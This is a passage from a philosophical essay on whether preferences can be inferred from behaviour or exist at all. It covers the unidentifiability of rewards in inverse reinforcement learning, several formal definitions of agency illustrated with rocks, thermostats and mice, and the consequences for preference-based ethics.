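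The paper also argues, but does not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated than these trivial ones. A sensible account has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle involving gambles, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

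A critic on LessWrong replied that this shows only that a sensible account is complicated. The rule-following pair is simpler only if the sensible account is more complicated than the simplest way of producing Ann's policy, which may well be to describe what she wants and how she goes wrong. In that case, the shortest program for the "rule" she follows would contain the sensible account, and the rule-following pair would be slightly longer than that account.

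The critic gave an example in which simplicity does seem to help. A man gives little to charity, always gives in public, and never checks whether his gifts do any good. One could say that he cares about the poor, and add a separate excuse for each of these facts. It is simpler to say that he wants people to think he cares.

Armstrong answered that a sensible account contains information the policy doesn't, namely which of Ann's actions are mistakes, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive this from behaviour. Nobody has a good program for producing human behaviour either, so it is too early to conclude much from that failure. Even if the critic is right, a difference of a couple of minus signs is only a weak reason to believe that Ann likes tea.

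### Preference as a stance

Armstrong drew a broader conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He wrote that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting people, whereas Armstrong's "preference stance" is a way of deciding what they want, so that somebody can give it to them. He thought even perfect prediction would not settle what people want. An AI might predict everything people do and still conclude that they are fully rational, with no biases, and in his view it would not be wrong.

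Armstrong attributed our agreement about what people want to empathy. People evolved goals, ideas about their own goals, and expectations of how others with such goals behave, all together. Reusing the same machinery for all three seems to have been easier than evolving a separate system for predicting others. So when Tom sees Ann drinking tea, he immediately thinks she likes it, as almost anybody would. Armstrong thought that for an observer without this machinery, the same explanation might be much more complicated than treating Ann as fully rational.

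This explains why people agree without assuming that they are right. But it works only if people are alike inside. Tom can use his own goals to predict what Ann will do because something in her works in much the same way. If Tom's goals help to produce his behaviour, and Ann's brain is built like his, it would be strange to say that her goals exist only in his head.

Armstrong's view is also milder than Eby's. He accepted that people have preferences "in a subjective sense", which they can partly define through empathy and self-reflection. But he denied that an outside observer who didn't share our empathy would have to attribute the same preferences to us.

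### Some things are hotter than others

A commenter called Veedrac, whose earlier remark had prompted Armstrong's post, compared preferences to temperature. Temperature can be measured on many scales, and the numbers can run in either direction. Anders Celsius's original scale gave boiling water 0 and freezing water 100. Neither direction is much simpler than the other, but boiling water is hotter than freezing water whichever scale is used. Veedrac argued that the choices Armstrong had found were likewise choices about how to represent preferences, and didn't show that preferences themselves are subjective.

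If Ann likes tea on one account, but on another she hates it and chooses badly, do the two accounts disagree about her? In the mathematics, a reward is only a number the planner uses. If that is all "liking" and "hating" mean, reversing both the reward and the planner is like turning Celsius's scale upside down, and the accounts describe the same woman in different notation.

Someone who brought Ann coffee because it has a higher number in the second account would then be misreading the notation, like someone trying to warm a house by raising the reading on one of Celsius's original thermometers, on which higher numbers meant colder temperatures.

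But if "hates tea" has its ordinary meaning, the accounts do disagree. Someone who hates tea finds it unpleasant and would be relieved if the café ran out. Ann's choices may not show whether this is true of her, but there are other facts about her. Either way, the reversed pair doesn't rule out a fact about what Ann likes.

Veedrac appealed to such facts, saying that he prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. He asked whether an outsider who fully understood conscious experience would still find no particular preferences in us. Eby could reply that feelings are not preferences, and the two do sometimes differ, as when a smoker craves cigarettes without enjoying them. But an outsider who knew that tea delights Ann and coffee disgusts her would usually have good reason to reject the account on which she hates tea.

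Temperature has an effect that doesn't depend on the scale used to measure it. Heat flows from a hot stone into cold water whether the scale gives hotter things higher or lower numbers. To make the same case for preferences without relying on how things feel, one would need to find something inside Ann that has effects of its own.

### Looking at the reasons

In the discussion of Connect Four, Nesov suggested that someone who could inspect the reasons behind a player's move might discover the player's aim from a single move, while someone who saw only the moves might never be sure of it.

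Suppose two computer programs play a four-in-a-row game identically. One looks up its move in a huge table that covers every position. The other looks ahead, gives a high score to positions in which it has completed a row of four, and picks the move that leads to the best score. Someone who reads the code can tell that the first follows a rule and the second works towards an outcome. Likewise, the two accounts of Ann would describe different processes in her head, even if they always predicted the same behaviour.

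In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguished three kinds of knowledge about an agent. "Black-box" knowledge means knowing what the agent would do in any circumstances. "White-box" knowledge also covers its internal parts and how they are connected. In the third kind, somebody has also labelled those parts "beliefs", "preferences" and so on. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a rule for getting from the state of a brain to the person's preferences.

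One does need such a rule, but some rules are better than others. A mechanic who opens an unfamiliar machine won't find a part marked "brake", but she can still find the brake, because pressing it slows the machine. Similarly, a part of Ann that ranked drinks and guided her choices would function as a preference, whatever anyone called it.

How a system learns can also help show whether a reward should have a plus or a minus sign. If Ann's brain learns from reward and treats each cup of tea as better than expected, that is some reason to give her reward for tea a plus sign. An opponent could reverse the signs in every part of her brain, including the parts that learn, but that would only rewrite the same description.

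It also helps to know how a system came about. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (undated) considers a version of Alexander's robot that learned by receiving rewards for blasting blue objects. This robot looks like a blue-minimiser that wasn't designed very well. An observer who learned that a surgical team had built it, and that the blue objects were dyed cancer cells, might suspect that the team meant it to destroy cancer. This history doesn't make the team's goal the robot's own, but an observer can use it to decide what to look for inside the robot.

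### What choices reveal with a little help

Despite the theorem, people infer preferences from behaviour with some success. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on the project's measure of quality. Such systems avoid the problem with Ann by assuming that people choose more or less well.

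Even with that assumption, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one account of Ann says that she goes to a café because she likes the tea. Another adds that she gets 5 units of reward for pushing the café door and loses 5 when she leaves. If she doesn't mind whether rewards come sooner or later, pushing the door always gets her in, and she always leaves eventually, then the extra amounts cancel out and the two accounts predict the same visits. In general, one can replace a reward r with

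r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average h of the next situation) − h(s)

where s is the situation, a is the action, β says how much later rewards count, and h gives any number one likes to each situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from a single environment can distinguish between such rewards.

Changing the environment can distinguish between some preferences that would otherwise produce the same behaviour. If the café is locked, Ann will go home if she only wants tea, but will keep pushing the door if she gets 5 units of reward for every push. According to Rawat and Rust, a theorem from 2021 shows that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the reward, apart from a constant added to all the numbers. But the theorem assumes that people choose well, so it doesn't rule out that Ann hates tea and always does the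 worst thing, which she could do in any environment.

The trivial utility function also fails when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe a version for people whose choices vary, which sets the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often they take it. This version always fits the observed choices perfectly, but it rewards the action for its own sake. If Ann usually turns left to reach the tea and somebody moves the tea to the right, it predicts that she will keep turning left. The trivial function can explain any behaviour only if its user can rewrite it whenever its predictions fail.

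Beliefs make the problem harder, since choices depend on them too. Suppose Ann's day could put her in ten situations, with two possible actions in each. By Rawat and Rust's count, fully describing her rewards, her patience, and her beliefs about what her actions lead to requires 211 unknown numbers, and her behaviour supplies only ten. Researchers have to assume the rest. Researchers studying professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer what they want.

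These assumptions can be wrong without anybody noticing. Researchers often assume they know the reward for one action in every situation, such as doing nothing, and calculate the other rewards from it. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can still fit all the observed behaviour but predict badly what people will do under a new policy. Some predictions hold whichever values are assumed, and researchers have recently been trying to identify them.

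Other recent papers have become similarly modest about what they try to recover:

- *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which rewards remain possible under several models of how people choose, and how wrong those models can be before the results become unreliable. It concludes that some ambiguity will always remain in practice, except perhaps in very narrow domains.
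- *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) asks what an agent might do in a new environment, given that its past behaviour only partly reveals how it thinks the world works.
- *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deals with a player who responds to another player's strategy. Watching one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to recover the player's exact reward, so the paper looks instead for a reward that would produce roughly the same responses.

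### Too many answers, or none?

Behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing, but that doesn't show that none of them is the right one. Similarly, if two sealed parcels weigh ten kilograms together, weighing them together again won't show how heavy each one is, even though each has a weight.

Armstrong could answer that nobody disputes that there are two parcels, whereas the question here is whether separate wants and planners exist. That is fair, but the theorem can't settle that question. It assumes the observer knows only Ann's policy, so it can't show that the other facts about her, including facts about her brain, don't settle it either.

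The same argument would count against what Eby wanted to keep. He said that people have behaviours that vary with circumstances, and these go well beyond anything an observer has seen. Suppose Ann has taken tea on each of the last 300 mornings. Her record fits a tendency to take tea, but it also fits a tendency to take tea until next Tuesday and vinegar from then on. Armstrong and Mindermann set this problem aside by assuming that the observer already knows what Ann would do in every situation. If we should give up preferences because the evidence fits too many of them, we should give up tendencies for the same reason, and Eby would be left with only a record of past behaviour.

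The theorem is also not a problem for someone who thinks, like Thoma, that the preferences in decision theory are patterns of choice. On that view, Ann prefers tea in all three accounts, because she would take it in all three. The accounts differ only for people who think that a preference is something behind the choice, and those people have a reason to examine more than the choice itself.

Some cases may still have no single answer. A man might smoke every morning and say every evening that he wants to stop. He may want cigarettes and be lying or mistaken in the evenings, or he may want to stop and plan badly. A complete account of his brain might show one process that makes him smoke and another that makes him regret it, without showing which is the real preference and which is the mistake. A tobacco company that wants to predict its sales and a doctor who wants to help him may reasonably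 answer differently. Armstrong's idea of a stance fits this case well because the answer depends partly on why somebody is asking, although the craving and the regret exist regardless of who asks.

The theorem also assumes that Ann can have preferences. Its definitions would apply equally well to the stone, which could be described as liking to fall and being good at it, or as hating to fall and being bad at avoiding it. Most people would reject both descriptions of the stone, and they would need a reason from outside the theorem to treat Ann differently.

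## Can agency be defined without depending on who is looking?

One reason to treat Ann differently from a falling stone is that she is an agent, something that acts rather than merely moves. A preference would then be whatever an agent steers towards. But this definition helps only if somebody can define "agent" without mentioning preferences. Otherwise it is circular, and Eby still lacks the account of preference he asked for, one that covers both burglar alarms and people.

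Computer scientists have proposed several mathematical definitions of agency since 2018. Most start from Dennett's idea that an agent is something we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But the resulting tests are quite different, as we can see by applying them to a falling rock, a thermostat and a person.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. One treats it as a device, which follows a rule such as "turn right at a wall". The other treats it as an agent, which usually takes the best available action for reaching some goal. If an observer starts out thinking that the two are equally likely, then

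P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The probabilities on the right are averages, one over the goals an agent might have and the other over the rules a device might follow.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in five mazes, and the experimenter has altered the layout each time. A mouse that seeks cheese would succeed in each maze with probability 0.9. A mouse that always turns left would succeed by luck with probability 0.5. Then

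P(five successes | seeks cheese) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590

P(five successes | always turns left) = 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031

P(agent | five successes) ≈ 0.590 ÷ (0.590 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95

Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the mouse turns towards the smell of cheese, which would also succeed in each maze with probability 0.9. The probability that the mouse is an agent falls to 50 per cent, though the mouse has done nothing different. If the observer considers both devices and gives them equal weight, the probability is about 66 per cent.

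A falling rock counts as a device. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown rock follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, switch on the heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A person should count as an agent, since a list of rules for everything Mia does to get her tea would be very long. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Part of it picks good moves by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that part would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is easy to say.

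They tested the method on a simulated triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, the method classified it as a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was a device was only about one in a thousand. The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was 92 per cent. Neither kind of hypothesis predicted its random moves well, but the method allows only those two options.

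In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. An observer whose model allowed for changes of goal would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, while one whose model didn't would find that a device explained the same path much better. People do change their minds, so the first model seems fairer, but the observer has to choose it before looking at the path.

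The observer also has to decide how much weight to give complicated hypotheses. The usual method gives shorter programs more weight. But any agent can be rewritten as a device by adding a planning program to its goal, so the agent hypothesis can gain only a limited advantage. Orseau and his colleagues therefore consider penalising devices for the computing time they need. The penalty would not count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers suggest counting the length of an agent's goal twice. That may be sensible, but nothing about the mouse or the rock determines how large the correction should be.

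### What would happen if actions had different effects?

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for blocking it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that a method that considers only what a system actually does may mistake this rock for an agent. They propose asking what the rock would do if the pipe were wider. It would stay the same size, whereas a plumber who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger plug.

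In their definition, agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. Let m stand for the way actions lead to outcomes, and π(m) for the policy the system settles on under m. Simplified a little, the system is an agent if

π(m) ≠ π(m′) for some m and m′

and if this difference disappears when its actions no longer have any effects. The second condition excludes things that merely react. A falling rock drifts when the wind changes, but it would drift in the same way if its path made no difference to anything.

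Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that seeks cheese should learn to choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, because it will then probably slide to the right.

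The same experiments can reveal what the mouse wants. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

This approach can also separate the two hypotheses that tied at 50 per cent. The experimenter could build mazes in which turning towards the smell always leads away from the cheese. After enough trials, a mouse that seeks cheese should turn away from the smell, while a mouse that only follows smells will keep turning towards it. A sceptic can propose a more complicated device that also learns to turn away, but a device that finds new ways to the cheese whenever the old ones fail is hard to distinguish from a mouse that wants cheese.

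The thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Eby similarly attributed the burglar alarm's values to its maker.

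By this test, people differ from the alarm, although he also thought they did not. Suppose the alarm's call goes to the burglar's friends instead of the police. The alarm will keep calling, but its owner will unplug it as soon as somebody tells her. She adapts by herself, without natural selection having to redesign her.

The definition applies only if the system is aware of the change. For the mouse, this can just mean that the experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle, so the condition does not have to assume that the mouse has a mind.

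A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the system. The modeller has to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes on one trial, from "mechanism" variables, which determine how the ordinary ones behave over many trials. Matt MacDermott, who had worked on this definition, later pointed out with other colleagues that a modeller can describe essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

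Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. Kenton and his colleagues analyse a learning program with an actor, which follows advice, and a critic, which tries to predict rewards. In a detailed model these are two agents with different goals, and in a coarser model the whole program is one agent. The researchers regard both models as accurate.

### Better than a random guess

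MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Since even a real agent may be clumsy, the assumption comes with an adjustable level of competence, β. For a single decision, the predicted probability of an action a in situation s is

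π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a)

When β is 0, this is a random guess, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses whichever β predicts best:

score = maximum over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

For a series of decisions, one adds up the terms in brackets.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β predicts exactly that, so the score is

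0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln ½ ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does one whose movements can't affect whether it gets cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a mouse wouldn't miss the cheese so reliably by accident. The researchers mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

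They also tested the measure on simulated travellers in a windy grid with a cliff. The score fell when the travellers made more random moves and when the goal became easier to reach. A traveller following the best route scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but between 16.8 and 21.4 when it covered two to four squares, since succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers instead looked for the goal that best fitted the travellers' behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The travellers kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described their behaviour better than the assigned one.

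The measure gives strange results for simpler things. A rock scores 0 if falling is its only option. But if the modeller also counts hovering, the rock scores the maximum of 0.69 for reaching the ground, as much as the perfect mouse. A reliable thermostat also scores close to 0.69 for each decision about the heating, while Mia, who takes tea on nine mornings out of ten, scores only about 0.37 a morning. Her total for keeping her daughter safe could be far higher than the thermostat's, because it would cover many more decisions, often with more than two options.

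The thermostat does well here because the measure compares a goal only with random guessing. It doesn't compare the goal with rules like the one about the switch, which made it unnecessary to mention wants in the heater example.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes one treats as possible goals. If these include the system's own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, just as the trivial utility function fits everything. If they leave out its real goal, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if a small difference at the start leads them into different surroundings. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system has no goal. Testing the system in altered surroundings or examining how it works inside might help.

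*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and also finds problems with looking for goals inside a system. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

### A goal for every rock

Instead of asking which systems are agents, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask when someone can consistently treat a system as if it were one. They describe the system only by its behaviour, as an object they call a transducer:

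π = (p, t)

Here p gives the probability of each possible output. After the system produces an output and receives an input, t gives a new transducer, which describes how the system will behave from then on.

The observer imagines surroundings ε for this system, in which a success signal may or may not occur. The system doesn't see the signal. These imaginary surroundings stand for what the system supposedly believes about the world and also for what it is supposedly trying to do. The interpretation is permissible if no other system would be more likely to succeed there:

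P(success at least once | π, ε) ≥ P(success at least once | π′, ε) for every π′

Every system has such an interpretation. If success is certain whatever happens, for instance, every behaviour does equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo, proves this. It also shows that if a system's behaviour involves no chance, there are surroundings in which no other behaviour does as well, because doing anything else makes success impossible. So one can consistently treat a falling rock as believing that hovering would make success impossible. The same argument works for the thermostat, and for Mia if her behaviour involves no chance.

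This is a problem for anyone who, like Orseau and his colleagues, hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour alone. Under their method, the rock's supposed belief can still count as a needlessly complicated explanation of its fall, but they need a justified way to weigh explanations, and their own adjustments to the weighting looked arbitrary. McGregor and colleagues agree that such trivial beliefs will rarely help to explain anything. They have no way yet of ranking the permissible interpretations, and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and other resources.

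The "absent-minded driver", a puzzle from decision theory, shows why limits might matter. In a simple version, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits, but can never remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he turns off with probability r each time, he succeeds with probability

(1 − r) × r

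which is highest, at one quarter, when r is ½. Somebody who assumed that the driver had a good memory would think he was behaving aimlessly, but for a driver with no memory this is the best way to reach the second exit.

Unusually, the framework also makes a system's supposed beliefs depend partly on its supposed goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once and can't tell whether it is in place X or place Y. There is a 90 per cent chance that it has already succeeded and is in X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it has failed so far and is in Y, where it needs action B. It should choose B, because a second success would add nothing. An observer can then treat it as being sure that it is in Y, although it is probably in X. This makes it even harder to keep knowledge while giving up preferences, as Eby wanted to do.

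### Is agency relative to a frame?

The four approaches give different answers about the same three things:

| | Falling rock | Thermostat | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Device | Borderline | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | An agent only together with its designers | Agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | 0, or the maximum if it could hover | Close to the maximum | Depends on the goal and the number of choices |
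| McGregor and colleagues | Anyone can treat it as an agent | Anyone can treat it as an agent | Anyone can treat her as an agent |

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. They start from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and argue that whether it meets them always depends on a choice somebody has made:

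- **It has a boundary.** When somebody feels their way with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- **It is the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. But whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.
- **It has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from silly ones.
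- **It adapts.** A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change in the program counts.

They call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that something is an agent only relative to one. They describe the argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later.

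Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from there being several to choose from. Some frames lead to much better predictions than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames on that basis. Some choices also make no difference to the verdict. A person with a stick is an agent whether or not the stick counts as part of her. The thermostat is an agent in some plausible frames and not in others, but a frame in which Mia isn't an agent has to leave out most of what she does. If somebody pushes her off a wall and a physicist records only her position in the air, she behaves just like the rock. That record correctly describes someone who can't steer, and it is consistent with her choosing tea after she lands.

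Something can also be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Neither is her one true velocity, but both would be facts even if nobody were watching. In the same way, once someone has specified the thermostat, the heater and the room temperature as the variables, it is a fact that the thermostat won't adapt to a reversed heater, and anyone can check this by reversing the heater.

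The comparison has limits. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, and all frames agree on certain things, such as whether two trains collide. Nobody has yet worked out similar rules for agency. Some of the frames for agency also describe an observer. Orseau and his colleagues call their probabilities subjective because these depend on what the observer knows and can compute. Eby could therefore accept the 95 per cent figure for the mouse and say that it is partly about whoever calculated it, but he couldn't say that about a frame that consists only of a thermostat, a heater and a room.

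### Gold, weeds and agents

Another objection is that agency isn't a "natural kind", a category that exists regardless of people's interests. Gold is a natural kind because all gold atoms have 79 protons and no other atoms do, whereas a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want. On this view, people are a tangle of impulses, habits and rules of thumb, and "agent" is a convenient summary of many facts about how a system keeps itself separate from its surroundings, handles information and makes decisions. The summary works well for people, who are fairly alike, but may be misleading for things built very differently.

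The objection resembles the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit thought that whether someone is the same person as 50 years ago depends entirely on other facts, such as how their memories and character are connected over time, and that once we know those facts, there is nothing further to discover. He was a reductionist, but he didn't conclude that there are no people.

Whether agency is a natural kind also depends on how strictly one defines the term. Agency probably isn't one if natural kinds need sharp boundaries, but it has a good claim if they only have to be useful in science, since evolution has repeatedly produced animals that sense their surroundings and move around to pursue food. Dandelions in a lawn are real even though "weed" isn't a botanical category. If "agent" is a category like "weed", Eby would be right that it reflects our interests, but it wouldn't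 follow that Mia has no preference for tea.

The objection is still useful as a warning. Someone who thinks of agents as a natural kind may suppose that they are all imperfect versions of one ideal, a being that maximises a single utility function. Three of the four formal approaches, all except the test by Kenton and his colleagues, may encourage this idea because they compare behaviour with the best way of reaching some goal. But a woman may prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and being a good lawyer to a bad one, without ranking writing against law. She needn't be a defective maximiser, and if she accepts only trades that are clear improvements, no series of trades can leave her worse off.

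### Does any definition answer Eby?

Three of the approaches use utility functions or success signals, but only as mathematical devices for making predictions. The definitions don't require the system to contain them, so they aren't circular in the sense of assuming preferences from the start. The problem is that Eby could accept most of these definitions. Saying that an observer predicts the mouse better by assuming a goal, or that one can consistently treat the rock as if it had beliefs, is very close to saying that preferences belong to the observer's model.

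The test by Kenton and his colleagues is more promising, because it depends on what the system itself would do. Their proof that the procedure identifies every agent correctly assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but the experiments don't require that assumption. The test also suggests a definition of preference. Suppose one action leads to x and another to y, and a system takes the action that leads to x. The effects are then swapped for long enough that the system can find out. If it changes its action to get x again, and does so after many different kinds of change, it prefers x to y.

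This definition mentions neither wants nor observers. It can be applied to alarms as well as people, with different results. The man with a sister on Mars meets the definition because if Omega switched what the two options did, he would switch his choice, even though he wouldn't remember it afterwards.

Eby might object that an engineer could add a sensor that reverses the switch when the heater is cooling the room, much as one could program Alexander's robot to guard its camera. But the improved thermostat would still fail if somebody left a window open and the only remedy was to shut it. The mouse can cope with more kinds of change than this thermostat, and Mia can cope with far more than the mouse can. On this definition, having preferences is a matter of degree. There may be no exact point at which preferences begin, but something can still definitely have them, just as some people are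 definitely tall even though there is no exact height at which tallness begins.

The definition works less well when a system can't act. A patient who wakes during an operation, unable to move, would strongly prefer the surgeon to stop, yet nothing she does depends on what the surgeon is doing. One could reply that she would tell him to stop if the paralysing drug wore off, but then her brain, rather than her conduct, makes it true that she has the preference now.

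## What happens to ethics if there are no preferences?

A patient who wakes during her operation gives the surgeon a reason to stop, even though she can't move or speak. One possible reason is that she is in pain. Another is that she wants him to stop. He would have a reason of this second kind even if she were unconscious but had refused the operation the day before. Eliminativists about preferences can apparently keep the first reason, but not the second.

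### Three theories that need preferences

Preference utilitarians hold that the right action is whichever best satisfies preferences, taking everybody's into account. Brian Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe without life, where nothing seems to matter. Then he adds Chris, who cares only about building towers of dominoes, and Dorothy, who cares only about preventing them and cares twice as much. If w is the strength of a preference, and s is 1 when an action satisfies it and −1 when the action frustrates it, then

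value of an action = sum of w × s over all preferences

Suppose a theory scores each action by adding the preferences for it and subtracting the preferences against it. If the preferences for building a tower total 1 and those against total 2, building it scores 1 − 2 = −1 and not building it scores −1 + 2 = 1, so the tower should not be built. If nobody has preferences, every action scores zero, and the theory implies that torture is no worse than any other action.

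According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well for them to the extent that they get what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, illustrate the appeal of these theories with Fred Feldman's character Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet rather than pleasure, gets it, and dies content. His life seems to have gone well. But if Stoicus had never wanted anything, we would have no basis in these theories for saying that his life went well or badly.

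Desires may also give a being moral status, which means that it counts morally for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a being has welfare if things can be good for it, and that having its desires satisfied is plausibly one of those things. If there are no desires, neither cats nor people can have moral status on this basis.

A reductionist can keep all three views, because finding out what a desire consists of doesn't prevent anyone from satisfying it. An eliminativist has to find another basis for ethics, but can still hold that some things matter.

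### Prediction and advice

One of Alexander's readers complained that eliminativism is fine for predicting people but doesn't help answer questions like "What should I do?" It also doesn't help us decide what goals to give a "friendly AI", LessWrong's term for a powerful artificial intelligence that would be good for humanity.

Alexander replied that one could say the same of evolutionary psychology, which had still corrected some bad ideas, such as that beauty was a property of women themselves or that every mind had access to a universal moral law. Evolutionary psychology doesn't determine what goals to give a machine, but it gives good reasons not to tell the machine to look up the moral law. He thought that philosophy often progresses by ruling out mistaken approaches, and noted that another common proposal was to have the machine find out what people prefer and do that. He added that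 he was less sure of his understanding of eliminativism.

If there are no preferences, it would be good to know this before building a machine to satisfy them. But evolutionary psychology explained why people find each other attractive without denying that they do, so it is a better model for reductionism than for eliminativism. Ruling out a line of inquiry also doesn't help someone who has to decide now. A perfect forecast that Alexander will eat at six tonight gives him no reason to eat at six. Sleeping better after an early dinner might give him one, but only if sleeping well matters to him or is good for him in some other way.

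### Feelings without wants

An eliminativist could base ethics on felt experience, as hedonistic utilitarians do. A toothache hurts whether or not anyone is trying to predict the sufferer's behaviour. Tomasik points out that experiences are also easier to count than preferences, because they happen at particular times. A person seems to have endless preferences that she never thinks about, such as a preference not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk.

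This approach gives up some moral judgements that many people would want to keep. Suppose a friend leaves you alone with her private diary. If she would never find out, and reading it would have no other effects, a hedonist has no objection to your reading it. A preference utilitarian can object that she doesn't want anyone to read it. Eby might accept this loss, since he thought people care only about experience.

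A more serious difficulty is that pleasure and pain may themselves depend on preferences. People with a condition called pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Tomasik doesn't think such pain is very bad, and suggests that a wish for pain to stop is part of what normally makes it bad. Pleasures such as soaking in a hot tub, eating chocolate cake and finishing a crossword feel quite different from one another. According to one group of theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, these experiences are pleasant because the person wants to have them. If those theories are right, giving up wants also means giving up pleasure.

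Hedonism could still be true without preferences if pleasure were a distinctive feeling, or a quality that experiences have to different degrees, as sounds have loudness. In Berridge's experiments, rats that wouldn't seek food still licked their lips at sugar water. This is some evidence that liking can exist without wanting, though the rats' faces don't show what they felt.

Other philosophers think that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them. An eliminativist could accept part of such a list, but friendship is harder to accept because friends seem to want things for each other.

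### A useful fiction

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that something really has desires only if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about that behaviour. A puppet fails this test, since it waves because of the puppeteer's thoughts about its waving. They compare Microsoft to a puppet. If Microsoft sues Google, a lawyer has to file the papers, and she files them because of what she believes about Microsoft's actions. So when journalists write that Microsoft wants a bigger share of some market, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this a useful fiction.

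Mia passes this test, but an eliminativist could still propose treating her preferences the way people treat Microsoft's. Courts would still enforce wills and doctors would still ask for consent, without anyone believing that people want things.

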